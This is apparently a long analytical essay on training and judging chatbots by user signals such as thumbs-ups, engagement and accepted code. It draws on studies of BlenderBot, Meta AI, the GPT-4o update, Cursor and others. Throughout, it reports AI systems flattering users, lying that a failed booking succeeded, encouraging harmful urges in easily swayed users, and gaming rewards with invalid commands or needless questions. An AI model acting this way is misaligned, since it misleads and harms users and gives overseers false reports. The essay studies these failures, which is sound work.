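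A company that treated length as a sign of satisfaction would count many of these conversations as successes. The users might indeed have been satisfied at the time. One of them told the chatbot "I think I love you", and another thanked it for being the best "mental lab partner". They reported the harm later, so a rating at the end of the conversation might also have missed it.

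## What happens when chatbots are trained or selected on user signals

A company that treats thumbs-ups or long conversations as signs of satisfaction can also build a chatbot to get more of them. The signal then has to be more reliable than when the company only measured it, because the company is now looking for whatever raises it. That includes kinds of answer that raise the signal without satisfying users, but were too rare in the old logs to make it look unreliable.

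In an invented example, 1,000 people with dripping taps tell a chatbot that they are about to replace the washer. A good answer would be to ask whether the tap has a ceramic cartridge instead of a washer, while a flattering one would be to praise the plan. The chatbot gives 600 good answers, of which 10 per cent get a thumbs-up, and 399 dull, unhelpful ones, of which 2 per cent do. It also gives one flattering answer, of a kind that gets a thumbs-up 30 per cent of the time. Good answers receive about 60 of the 68 thumbs-ups, so an analyst would conclude that a thumbs-up reliably indicates a good answer.

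The mildest way to use the signal is to choose between finished models by comparing how many thumbs-ups they get. Re-ranking optimizes for it more strongly. The chatbot drafts, say, 20 answers to every message, and software shows the one it predicts is most likely to get a thumbs-up. Training optimizes for the signal most strongly, because it changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, then repeats the process on the new answers.

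| Use of the signal | Good answers | Flattering answers | Thumbs-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.1% | 6.8% |
| Switch to a model with more good answers | 70% | 0.1% | 7.6% |
| Show the best-scoring of 20 candidates | 98% | 2% | 10.4% |
| Train until thumbs-ups can rise no further | 0% | 100% | 30% |

Thumbs-ups rise with each row, while good answers first become more common and then disappear. Re-ranking works well here because only about 2 per cent of sets of 20 candidates contain a flattering answer, but training can make such rare answers common. In practice, developers stop well short of the last row by adding other rewards and penalising the model for moving far from where it started. A company can also combine training and selection by training several models on the signal and then using it to choose between them.

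### Re-ranking BlenderBot's replies

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several user signals under the same moderate selection pressure. The researchers used 3.1 million messages that people had sent to BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, and the same number of replies from the bot. For each signal, they trained a model to predict from the conversation so far whether a reply would produce that signal. BlenderBot then drafted 20 replies, and the model picked the one with the highest score.

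Five paid online workers compared each chosen reply with BlenderBot's usual one. The net win rate below is the share of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the share it lost. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The language model GPT-3.5 labelled whether each reply was controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90 per cent of the time.

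| Target for the user's next message | Net win rate | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| At least 5 words | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12.0* | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| Positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5* | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Getting any reply at all was the worst target. The workers liked the results no better than usual, and controversial chatbot replies became more common, possibly because they provoked people into answering. As on X, a user's reply counts the same even if it was written to argue. Aiming for long messages produced the chatbot replies that workers liked most, but also more unfriendly ones, so average ratings can improve even as unwanted replies become more common.

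The percentages are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies for each target. With so few, the drop in controversial replies to 8.5 per cent is probably real, the rise to 24.5 per cent is borderline, and the differences in unfriendliness could be due to chance. Pang and colleagues add that fewer controversial replies may not be an improvement if the chatbot avoids serious subjects such as injustice. The workers only read the replies, and nobody tested the re-ranked chatbot with the public to see whether its users were more satisfied.

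### More and more weight on hearts

In a later Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly they optimised for a signal, rather than which signal they used. They used the heart that people can add to the Meta AI chatbot's answers. They call it an implicit signal, although users give it knowingly. Only about 0.1 per cent of answers get one.

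The researchers trained a reward model, software that scores answers, to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to get hearts, the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in A/B tests. It was therefore very good at predicting which finished models would get more hearts. Hearts were less useful for predicting other outcomes. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had only 8 per cent higher odds of being active in their second week.

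Han and colleagues then trained three models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both scored by reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements. The models differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each model, a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28 per cent.

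The answers became more "positive and bubbly". Helpfulness scores fell, and fell further at the highest weight, while safety scores fell in both trained models. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the reward model tended to score refusals lower. Too much weight on hearts also led the model to repeat sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give hearts at the end of a friendly conversation. Developers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to reward. The test measured hearts, so it can't show whether the 28 per cent came from greater satisfaction or more goodbyes.

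### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, the same kind of problem reached the main version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the release, automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

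OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users, and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began returning users to an earlier version, which took about a day.

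These events are documented, as is OpenAI's decision to put the A/B tests ahead of its testers' concerns. OpenAI is less certain about the cause. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that thumbs ratings probably amplified the shift because users can favour agreeable answers. Adding a reward can weaken the main signal even if the existing rewards stay the same. If the main signal has 80 of 100 units of weight and a new one adds 25, the main signal's share falls from 80 to 64 per cent. But OpenAI's account contains no comparison between two models that differ only in the thumbs signal, so it doesn't establish how much that signal contributed. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

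Later reporting is more definite. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. They also report that the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, and four employees said that users of this version were more likely to return each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the version too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but OpenAI gave more weight to the usage measures in its decision.

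OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and these included the earlier version that OpenAI restored. According to ziyunli's notes on the *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on people's preferences between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions with a lot of this training did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning, and some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

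The favourable A/B tests may have measured people's preferences correctly. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who may not have been typical, and some people remained attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users were still using it daily, according to Fortune (2026). Some protested, partly because its successor seemed cold. These people were satisfied by their own judgement, but the tests could not show whether being agreed with had helped them.

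OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and let volunteers try some models early. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But pressure to raise usage continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects in June 2026, though such a demand is not a finding of wrongdoing.

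### When only a few users are easily swayed

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in simulations that training on user feedback could produce worse behaviour than flattery, and that the harm could be limited to very few people (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly trained small models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B, on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models.

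In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. The user could not see the failure and tended to respond badly when told of an error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as drug use. The researchers set 2 per cent of these users to reward encouragement, and the background text described them as, for example, gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It also did this when the text did not mention gullibility, as long as something else identified these users.

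Manipulation that works on only a few users would barely show up in an A/B test. Suppose half of 10,000 users give a thumbs-up, and manipulation raises the rate to 90 per cent among the 200 who are easily swayed. The total rises from 5,000 to 5,080, or from 50 to 50.8 per cent, which a company might record as a small success.

Two remedies worked only in part. Williams and colleagues had another language model remove conversations it flagged as harmful before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the trained model learned to talk people out of their trips instead. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. With 2 per cent of users easily swayed, the trained model scored no differently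 from the original on those tests. The sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised could therefore miss behaviour that appears only with certain users.

The experiment shows that training on user signals can lead a chatbot to single out people who are easily swayed, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Real users would also give fainter clues about how easily they are swayed, although a chatbot with a memory of past conversations would have more clues to use.

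### Meta's character chatbots

Meta has since reported a long effort to increase engagement while keeping user signals at a distance from the training. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They judged each public version in a seven-day A/B test, using two measures:

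breadth = the share of periods in which a user engaged, averaged over all users

depth = total engagement ÷ number of users who engaged at all

Depth can mislead when reported alone. If 50 people send 2 messages each and another 50 send 20 each, depth is 11 messages per person. If the first 50 give up, depth rises to 20, although the total falls from 1,100 messages to 1,000. Breadth would also fall, so it is a good idea to report both.

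Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised both measures, by up to 8.8 per cent for breadth and 19.4 per cent for depth. New features explain some of these gains. Letting characters create images on request, for example, raised breadth by 1.7 per cent. The model also got better at staying in character, as the share of its replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in the second version to 5.8 per cent in the eighth. It lost some ability elsewhere, scoring 50.5 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0 per cent for Meta's general-purpose model of the same size.

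Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators, who compared how engaging replies were. They also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but decided that these were unsafe to use directly in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer and not to a clarifying question, so the model that predicted thumbs-up scored long answers above useful questions. Users also gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. Nie and colleagues therefore used these predictions only to help choose which of several drafted replies to include in the training examples, which limits how much the signal can influence the model.

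Version 12 showed why they were cautious, even though its main reward came from annotators. A reward model trained on public conversations scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 per cent of the time. Version 12 also used more emojis, while breadth barely changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. The team now aims for a win rate of about 60 per cent, keeps it below 65 per cent, and treats a wide gap between the two reward models as a warning.

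These safeguards detect when a reward model no longer predicts engagement, but they would not show whether engagement reflects satisfaction, because engagement was the goal. If version 12 had kept people talking by making them feel guilty for leaving, both measures might have risen, and those figures would have given the team no reason to call it a failure.

### Learning from accepted code

The most favourable reports come from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how they trained it on which suggestions people accept. A simplified version of their reward gives 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

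0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore raises the model's expected reward only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Rewarding acceptances without penalising rejections would have encouraged the model to interrupt constantly.

Cursor's new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. These figures imply that the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. They probably welcome having fewer interruptions. But Cursor trained the model on acceptance, and programmers often delete code soon after accepting it.

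Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, partly on how users respond to its work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' responses, updates the model, tests it and releases it again. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The agent also responded 10.3 per cent faster, which may partly explain why users responded better.

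Cursor's Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its training. Cursor discarded cases in which the agent issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one when it was likely to fail at a task, which avoided a penalty. Later, it began asking too many clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward. Like Meta's thumbs ratings, which had discouraged clarifying questions, the earlier reward did not measure whether a question was worth asking.

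Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people who are trying to get something done will object. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is correct, but the condition needs evidence.

### What the better results had in common

Nobody has varied these systems one feature at a time, so any explanation is partly a guess. The systems differ in how easily users can discover a bad answer. A programmer who accepts faulty code often has to repair it, whatever praise came with it. The simulated travellers could not see that their booking had failed, so they rewarded the chatbot for lying about it. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave their job may not learn for years whether the advice was good.

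Weak optimization pressure also seems to help, as with the lower weight on hearts and Meta's ceiling on win rates. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Cursor updates its model several times a day. Cursor relied on finding loopholes quickly, which depended on monitoring measures other than the reward, such as how often the agent edited code. Liu and colleagues also needed a separate measure. Only by testing their models on separate questions did they discover that training on complaints made answers to complex requests worse. OpenAI had expert testers as a separate check, but did not let their feedback stop the release.

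The successes are also less certain than the failures, because Meta judged its characters by engagement, and Cursor judged its models by acceptance and by signals close to those it trained on. The GPT-4o update also looked successful by that standard until OpenAI released it to everyone.

Cursor expects its agents to work for hours before a user returns. Users would then give feedback less often, but they would be judging a finished result, so an agent's pleasant manner should influence them less. But longer tasks also require users to trust more of the work without checking it, and users who can't check it may still reward an agent for claiming to have finished.

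## Which assumptions from search hold for language model answers

Search companies spent two decades learning how clicks, dwell time and repeated queries relate to satisfaction, and it is tempting to apply what they learned to chatbots. People ask chatbots many of the questions they used to type into a search engine, and they leave similar records behind. If the same acts express the same feelings, the old interpretations should still work. That argument relies on five assumptions:

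1. An act means the same thing in both settings.
2. The user is choosing among alternatives.
3. The user can tell whether the answer met their need.
4. The answer does not change the standard by which the user judges it.
5. The unit is comparable, whether it is a query, a message, a conversation or a task that an agent carries out.

Satisfaction is harder to infer when a behaviour no longer means what it did in search, or when users had no alternatives to choose from, but a company can still ask them how satisfied they are. Asking helps less when users can't tell a good answer from a bad one, or when the answer has changed their idea of what a good one is. The company may then measure satisfaction perfectly and still learn little about whether the answer was useful.

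### What an act means

As in search, rephrasing a question usually means that the answer missed the point. But people click on a search result to get an answer, while a chatbot's user already has one and may click a link to check it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment that put a "Web Search" button beside a chatbot and encouraged people to fact-check with it. A click on the button could come from doubt about the answer or from a habit of checking everything, much as a long visit to a page listed below an AI overview can be evidence for or against the overview.

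People also check a chatbot's answers in places the company that runs it can't see. In a pilot, the button opened a simple version of the search engine DuckDuckGo, and participants stopped using it and went to Google. A company with only its own logs would have concluded that those people trusted the answer enough not to check.

### What the user could have chosen instead

In search, a click on result 3 suggests that the user preferred it to result 2, because they probably saw both. Most chatbots give one answer at a time, so accepting it shows only that the user thought it better than nothing, or that asking again seemed too much trouble. The assumption that the user chose between alternatives holds when people compare two answers side by side, or when they regenerate an answer and then copy the new one.

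Even when a chatbot returns a list to choose from, the user's own question limits what is on it. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) had people in New York and New Jersey pick an event from several thousand on the ticket site Ticketmaster. They randomly assigned each participant menus with a keyword box, a chatbot, or menus with a search box powered by a language model. Some participants could win tickets to the event they picked, which gave them a reason to choose well. They also reported how much the event was worth to them, under a method that made honesty their best strategy.

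People with the combined tool valued their event about 22 per cent more than people with only the chatbot, who also did worse than people with ordinary menus. The chatbot's users spent 26 per cent longer on the task and were less satisfied with the search and the event. Without a menu, they asked for kinds of event the catalogue didn't contain or searched too narrowly, and then often took one of the first suggestions. Newer models did no better than an old one. People looking for a particular artist, team or venue did as well with chat as with menus, so the problem was mainly with open-ended browsing.

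Everyone in the experiment had to make a selection, so counting selections would not have revealed any of this. An operator who interpreted the extra time as a sign of interest would have ranked the worst interface first.

### Whether users can tell a good answer from a bad one

Users' judgement also deserves trust in the event study. Their satisfaction ratings mostly agreed with the values they put on their events, and nobody else is better placed to say which concert a person would like. But both measures came from the same people before they had attended anything, so the agreement does not show that they would have enjoyed the events.

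Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, randomly assigned 90 Americans to use either a conventional search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. Each person made five choices, each between two cars. The correct choice was the car with more cargo space relative to its length. For the last choice, the researchers picked a car whose cargo space the tool often got wrong, because it gave the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down.

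| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the last choice | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

Participants' higher rating of the language model was partly reasonable, because it was twice as fast and just as accurate on four of the five choices. But they also rated the two tools as equally reliable, which suggests that those who received the wrong figure did not notice.

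Their behaviour would have misled an analyst too. The next table covers the 51 people who used the language model for the last choice.

| Queries | People | Chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 or more | 11 | 11 |

In search, stopping after one query usually counts as a good sign and repeated queries as a bad one. Here, 23 of the 30 people who stopped after one query were wrong, and everyone who asked at least four was right. The persistent users seem to have asked simpler questions, which the tool answered correctly, while most of the others pasted in the whole problem. They were no more suspicious than the others, and nobody who saw the wrong figure asked for it again.

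In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a measurement red when the model had given it a low probability. On the difficult choice, accuracy rose from 26 per cent without colours to 53 per cent with red alone and 58 per cent when green also marked the more probable figures. Ratings of the experience were 4.2 without colours, 3.9 with red alone and 3.7 with both, but these differences could be due to chance. A company choosing between these designs by satisfaction ratings would have had no reason to add the colours, even though they doubled accuracy where it was lowest.

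*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions about videos with an AI's help. When the AI gave a false but plausible answer, up to 51.3 per cent accepted it without checking the video. The figure was highest for long videos, which take the most effort to check. Participants' confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 and hardly varied between conditions. So checking an answer has to be easy enough that users do it, not just possible.

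Chatbots do not always leave people worse informed than search engines do. In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 194 people to use a search engine or a chatbot to research a familiar debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The researchers then counted the new arguments people could list and scored their reasoning. They had predicted that chatbot users would do worse on both measures, but found no significant difference, although chatbot users spent longer with their tool.

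Earlier comparisons that Yu and colleagues summarise were less favourable to language models. Xu and colleagues found that people finished faster and were more satisfied with ChatGPT than with Google, but that it struggled with fact-checking tasks. Melumad and Yun found, across 10,462 participants, that people developed shallower knowledge from language models' summaries than from web searches. The effect on learning evidently depends on the topic, the tool and the test. People can be more satisfied with a chatbot whether they learn more or less from it, so we can't infer from their satisfaction which happened.

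### Feeling faster and being faster

Users' judgments of whether an answer works seem most trustworthy in programming, because users can run the code and see. They can't check whether an assistant saved them time in the same way, because they don't see how long the work would have taken without it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared how much time developers thought AI saved them with how much it actually saved. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20 per cent, but it had increased it by 19 per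 cent.

The slowdown applies to early 2025 and to developers who already knew their code very well. A follow-up by METR (2026) covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, with newer tools. Tasks with AI took 18 per cent less time for developers from the first study and 4 per cent less for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included no change. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

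Turning down paid work is a much greater sacrifice than pressing a thumbs-up, so it is good evidence that these developers preferred working with AI. They may also have been right that it made them faster. But we can't infer the size of the gain from their preference, and the first study shows that developers can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

A gain in speed can also overstate the gain in value. In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. One reason is that people take on tasks because AI makes them quick, such as building an interactive dashboard their project hardly needs.

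Even the lower estimates may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier mismatch, gave the lowest figures of any group. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR knew of only one study that had measured both perceived and actual gains in the same people, the 2025 trial, so nobody knows whether the gap between them has closed. Until someone repeats the comparison, a company should not use programmers' sense of speed, or an acceptance rate that correlates with it, to measure time saved.

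### When the answer changes the user's standard

If a user's program crashes on an empty file, the user can judge a fix by whether the program then opens the file or crashes again. No explanation can change that standard, as long as the user set it before seeing the answer and an agent doesn't rewrite the test.

Someone who asks whether they owe a friend an apology has no such test. If a chatbot convinces them that they behaved well, they will also think its advice was sound. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this in which 800 Americans each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite (Cheng, Lee and colleagues,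 2025, preprint). The table shows how average answers differed between the two groups.

| | Approving chatbot, compared with the disapproving one |
|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 10% lower |

The approving version did better on both measures that a company would normally collect, and its users also trusted it more. These results cannot confirm one another, because they may all have the same cause.

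Nobody knew who had been right in the quarrels in the live experiment, so it alone does not show that approval misled people. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves as the person in a dispute whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Approval again made them surer that they were right. When they wrote to the other person, 50 per cent of those who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others. Cheng and colleagues also told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. The AI label lowered participants' ratings of the reply but did not significantly reduce its effect on their judgement, so ratings were also a poor guide to influence.

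One weakness is that the study compared flattery only with outright disapproval, so some of the preference may have been relief at not being condemned. A tactful chatbot that raised the friend's point of view might have scored better. The researchers did not include a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval.

A more careful survey would not solve the problem. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, and 60 of them owe an apology. A frank chatbot tells those 60 that they should apologize and convinces 40 of them. It correctly reassures the other 40 people that they were right. If people are satisfied when they agree with the advice, 80 are satisfied. A flattering chatbot tells all 100 that they were right and convinces 95, so 95 are satisfied even though 60 people got wrong advice.

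| | Frank chatbot | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 80 | 95 |
| Users who think it judged the quarrel correctly | 80 | 95 |
| Users it in fact advised correctly | 100 | 40 |

Asking users about accuracy instead of satisfaction gives the same wrong ranking, because they answer both questions based on what the chatbot led them to believe. Web pages can change people's minds too, but a list of search results usually includes pages by several authors, some of whom may disagree.

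There is some evidence of the same pattern in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

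The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions from users who had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and then saying "it wasn't me".

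That last contrast suggests that thumbs ratings reflect harm once people notice it. However, the contrast is partly a result of the method, because the software often recognised such cases by the regret that users expressed. The ratings came only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more cautious answer. A thumbs-up for a scripted message may only mean that it was well written. Still, these results and the favourable A/B tests of the GPT-4o update are hard to reconcile with the idea that users dislike this kind of help and will say so.

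Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to select the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the answers in general, so using the reward model neither reproduced users' apparent preference for disempowering answers nor counteracted it.

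A company that suspects its answers are changing users' standards can record those standards before the conversation. If a user wants to know whether they owe a friend an apology, the company could first ask how likely they think it is and what would change their mind. It could ask the user again a month later, or ask the friend.

### A query, a message or a whole task

A single question in a new conversation is much like a search query. Someone who asks for the diameter of a standard tap washer has one need, gets one answer and can judge it as they would a results page.

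The comparison fails when an agent works through many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each has a 98 per cent chance of being right, and any mistake spoils the result. The agent then completes the task correctly about 67 per cent of the time (0.98²⁰). A company that scored each step would report 98 per cent success, while a third of its users got a result that didn't work. Step scores can also understate satisfaction, because an agent that makes five mistakes and repairs them all may leave its user fully satisfied.

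It is also harder to tell how much time a user spent on a task. METR found its time records unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, because they worked on other things while they waited. Dwell time has no obvious equivalent there, since a user might spend an hour between messages carefully reviewing the answer or working on another project. A thumbs-up may refer to the last message or to everything before it, so a company should ask about the finished task and say which task it means.

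### Replacing the user with another judge

If users can't always judge an answer, a company might ask an expert or a language model to judge it instead. An expert can catch the wrong cargo figure or the wrong medical advice. But that measures correctness, and an expert who doesn't know which tap the user has may approve an answer about the wrong tap. Outside assessors of search sessions had the same difficulty, and their usefulness ratings correlated with users' ratings at only 0.41.

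Language models are cheaper, but they lack the same information. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied a deep-research tool, software that reads scientific papers and writes a report on a question. The tool inferred what users knew and cared about from papers they selected, suggested ways to tailor the report to them, and made the changes they approved. It had done well in automatic tests with simulated users.

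Twenty-one computer science researchers then tried it with their own questions in 90-minute interviews. They were satisfied with 73 per cent of what it produced. The automatic tests had missed all nine of their most common complaints, which included suggestions that would have narrowed the report too much and general claims about the user's work that were true of only one paper.

The researchers next asked four language models to predict which items the users had liked. The models received the material the users had seen, a definition of each kind of complaint and six examples. For every item a user disliked, the test included two that the same user had liked, so always guessing "liked" would be right about two thirds of the time. None of the models did significantly better than that.

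The models' judgments may still have reflected some of the users' preferences, since a model can identify some complaints correctly and still do worse than always guessing the same answer if it raises too many false alarms. The study covers one tool and a few users, and Balepur and colleagues allow that other instructions or more training data might help. A trained model did predict ratings of AI overviews moderately well when it was also given data on the user's behaviour. But some complaints depend on facts that only the user has, such as the complaint that a statement about the user was accurate but unimportant.

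Outside judges therefore work best alongside users, with each assessing what they are equipped to assess. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) divides the work this way. The researchers offered the study to 5,960 American adults and compared an ordinary chatbot with two agents that helped people prepare for a medical appointment. Clinicians rated the conversations for safety, appropriateness and completeness, while participants said whether they felt prepared and satisfied. Both groups favoured the agents. However, clinicians rated safety similarly high for all three systems, so the agreement doesn't show that patients would have noticed unsafe advice.

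### Three questions and the signals to trust

How much a company should trust its users' behaviour as a sign of satisfaction depends on what they asked. For example, it could differ for people who ask a chatbot what to use instead of buttermilk in pancakes, how to stop a program crashing on an empty file, or whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood-pressure tablets.

| | Buttermilk | Crashing program | Ibuprofen |
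|---|---|---|---|
| When the user finds out whether the answer was good | At breakfast | On running the program | Possibly never |
| Signals to trust most | A rating after the meal | The program passes a test written beforehand, and the fix is still there a week later | A clinician's check of the answer |
| Signals to trust least | Thanks before cooking | Accepting the code before running it, or feeling faster | Thanks, a thumbs-up, silence or a return visit |

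Someone who makes pancakes from a language model's recipe is the best judge of them, so a rating after breakfast measures both satisfaction and usefulness. Returning for another recipe is weaker evidence of both. These signals are not reliable evidence of usefulness for every question about food. Someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps may eat it without falling ill and never learn that the advice was dangerous.

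A test is better evidence of whether the program works than anything the programmer writes in the chat. A message like "Still crashes" is also strong evidence, because the programmer has just seen it happen. Neither the test nor the message shows whether the fix introduced a security flaw, which requires a separate check, or whether the chatbot saved time, which requires an experiment.

The ibuprofen will probably relieve the headache whether or not it is safe with those tablets, so a wrong answer can produce a satisfied user who comes back the next time something hurts. People may also prefer more familiar advice. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) describes a study that asked people in urban India whether they would accept advice from a chatbot that followed medical guidelines or from one that matched local norms. A company that counted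 acceptance as success could not tell a correct answer from a familiar one.

The patient's messages are still worth reading, because a clinician can judge whether the advice is right for a typical patient, but only the patient can report that they didn't understand it or that they also have kidney disease. Such messages should count for more than thumbs-ups because they contain facts that could change the answer.
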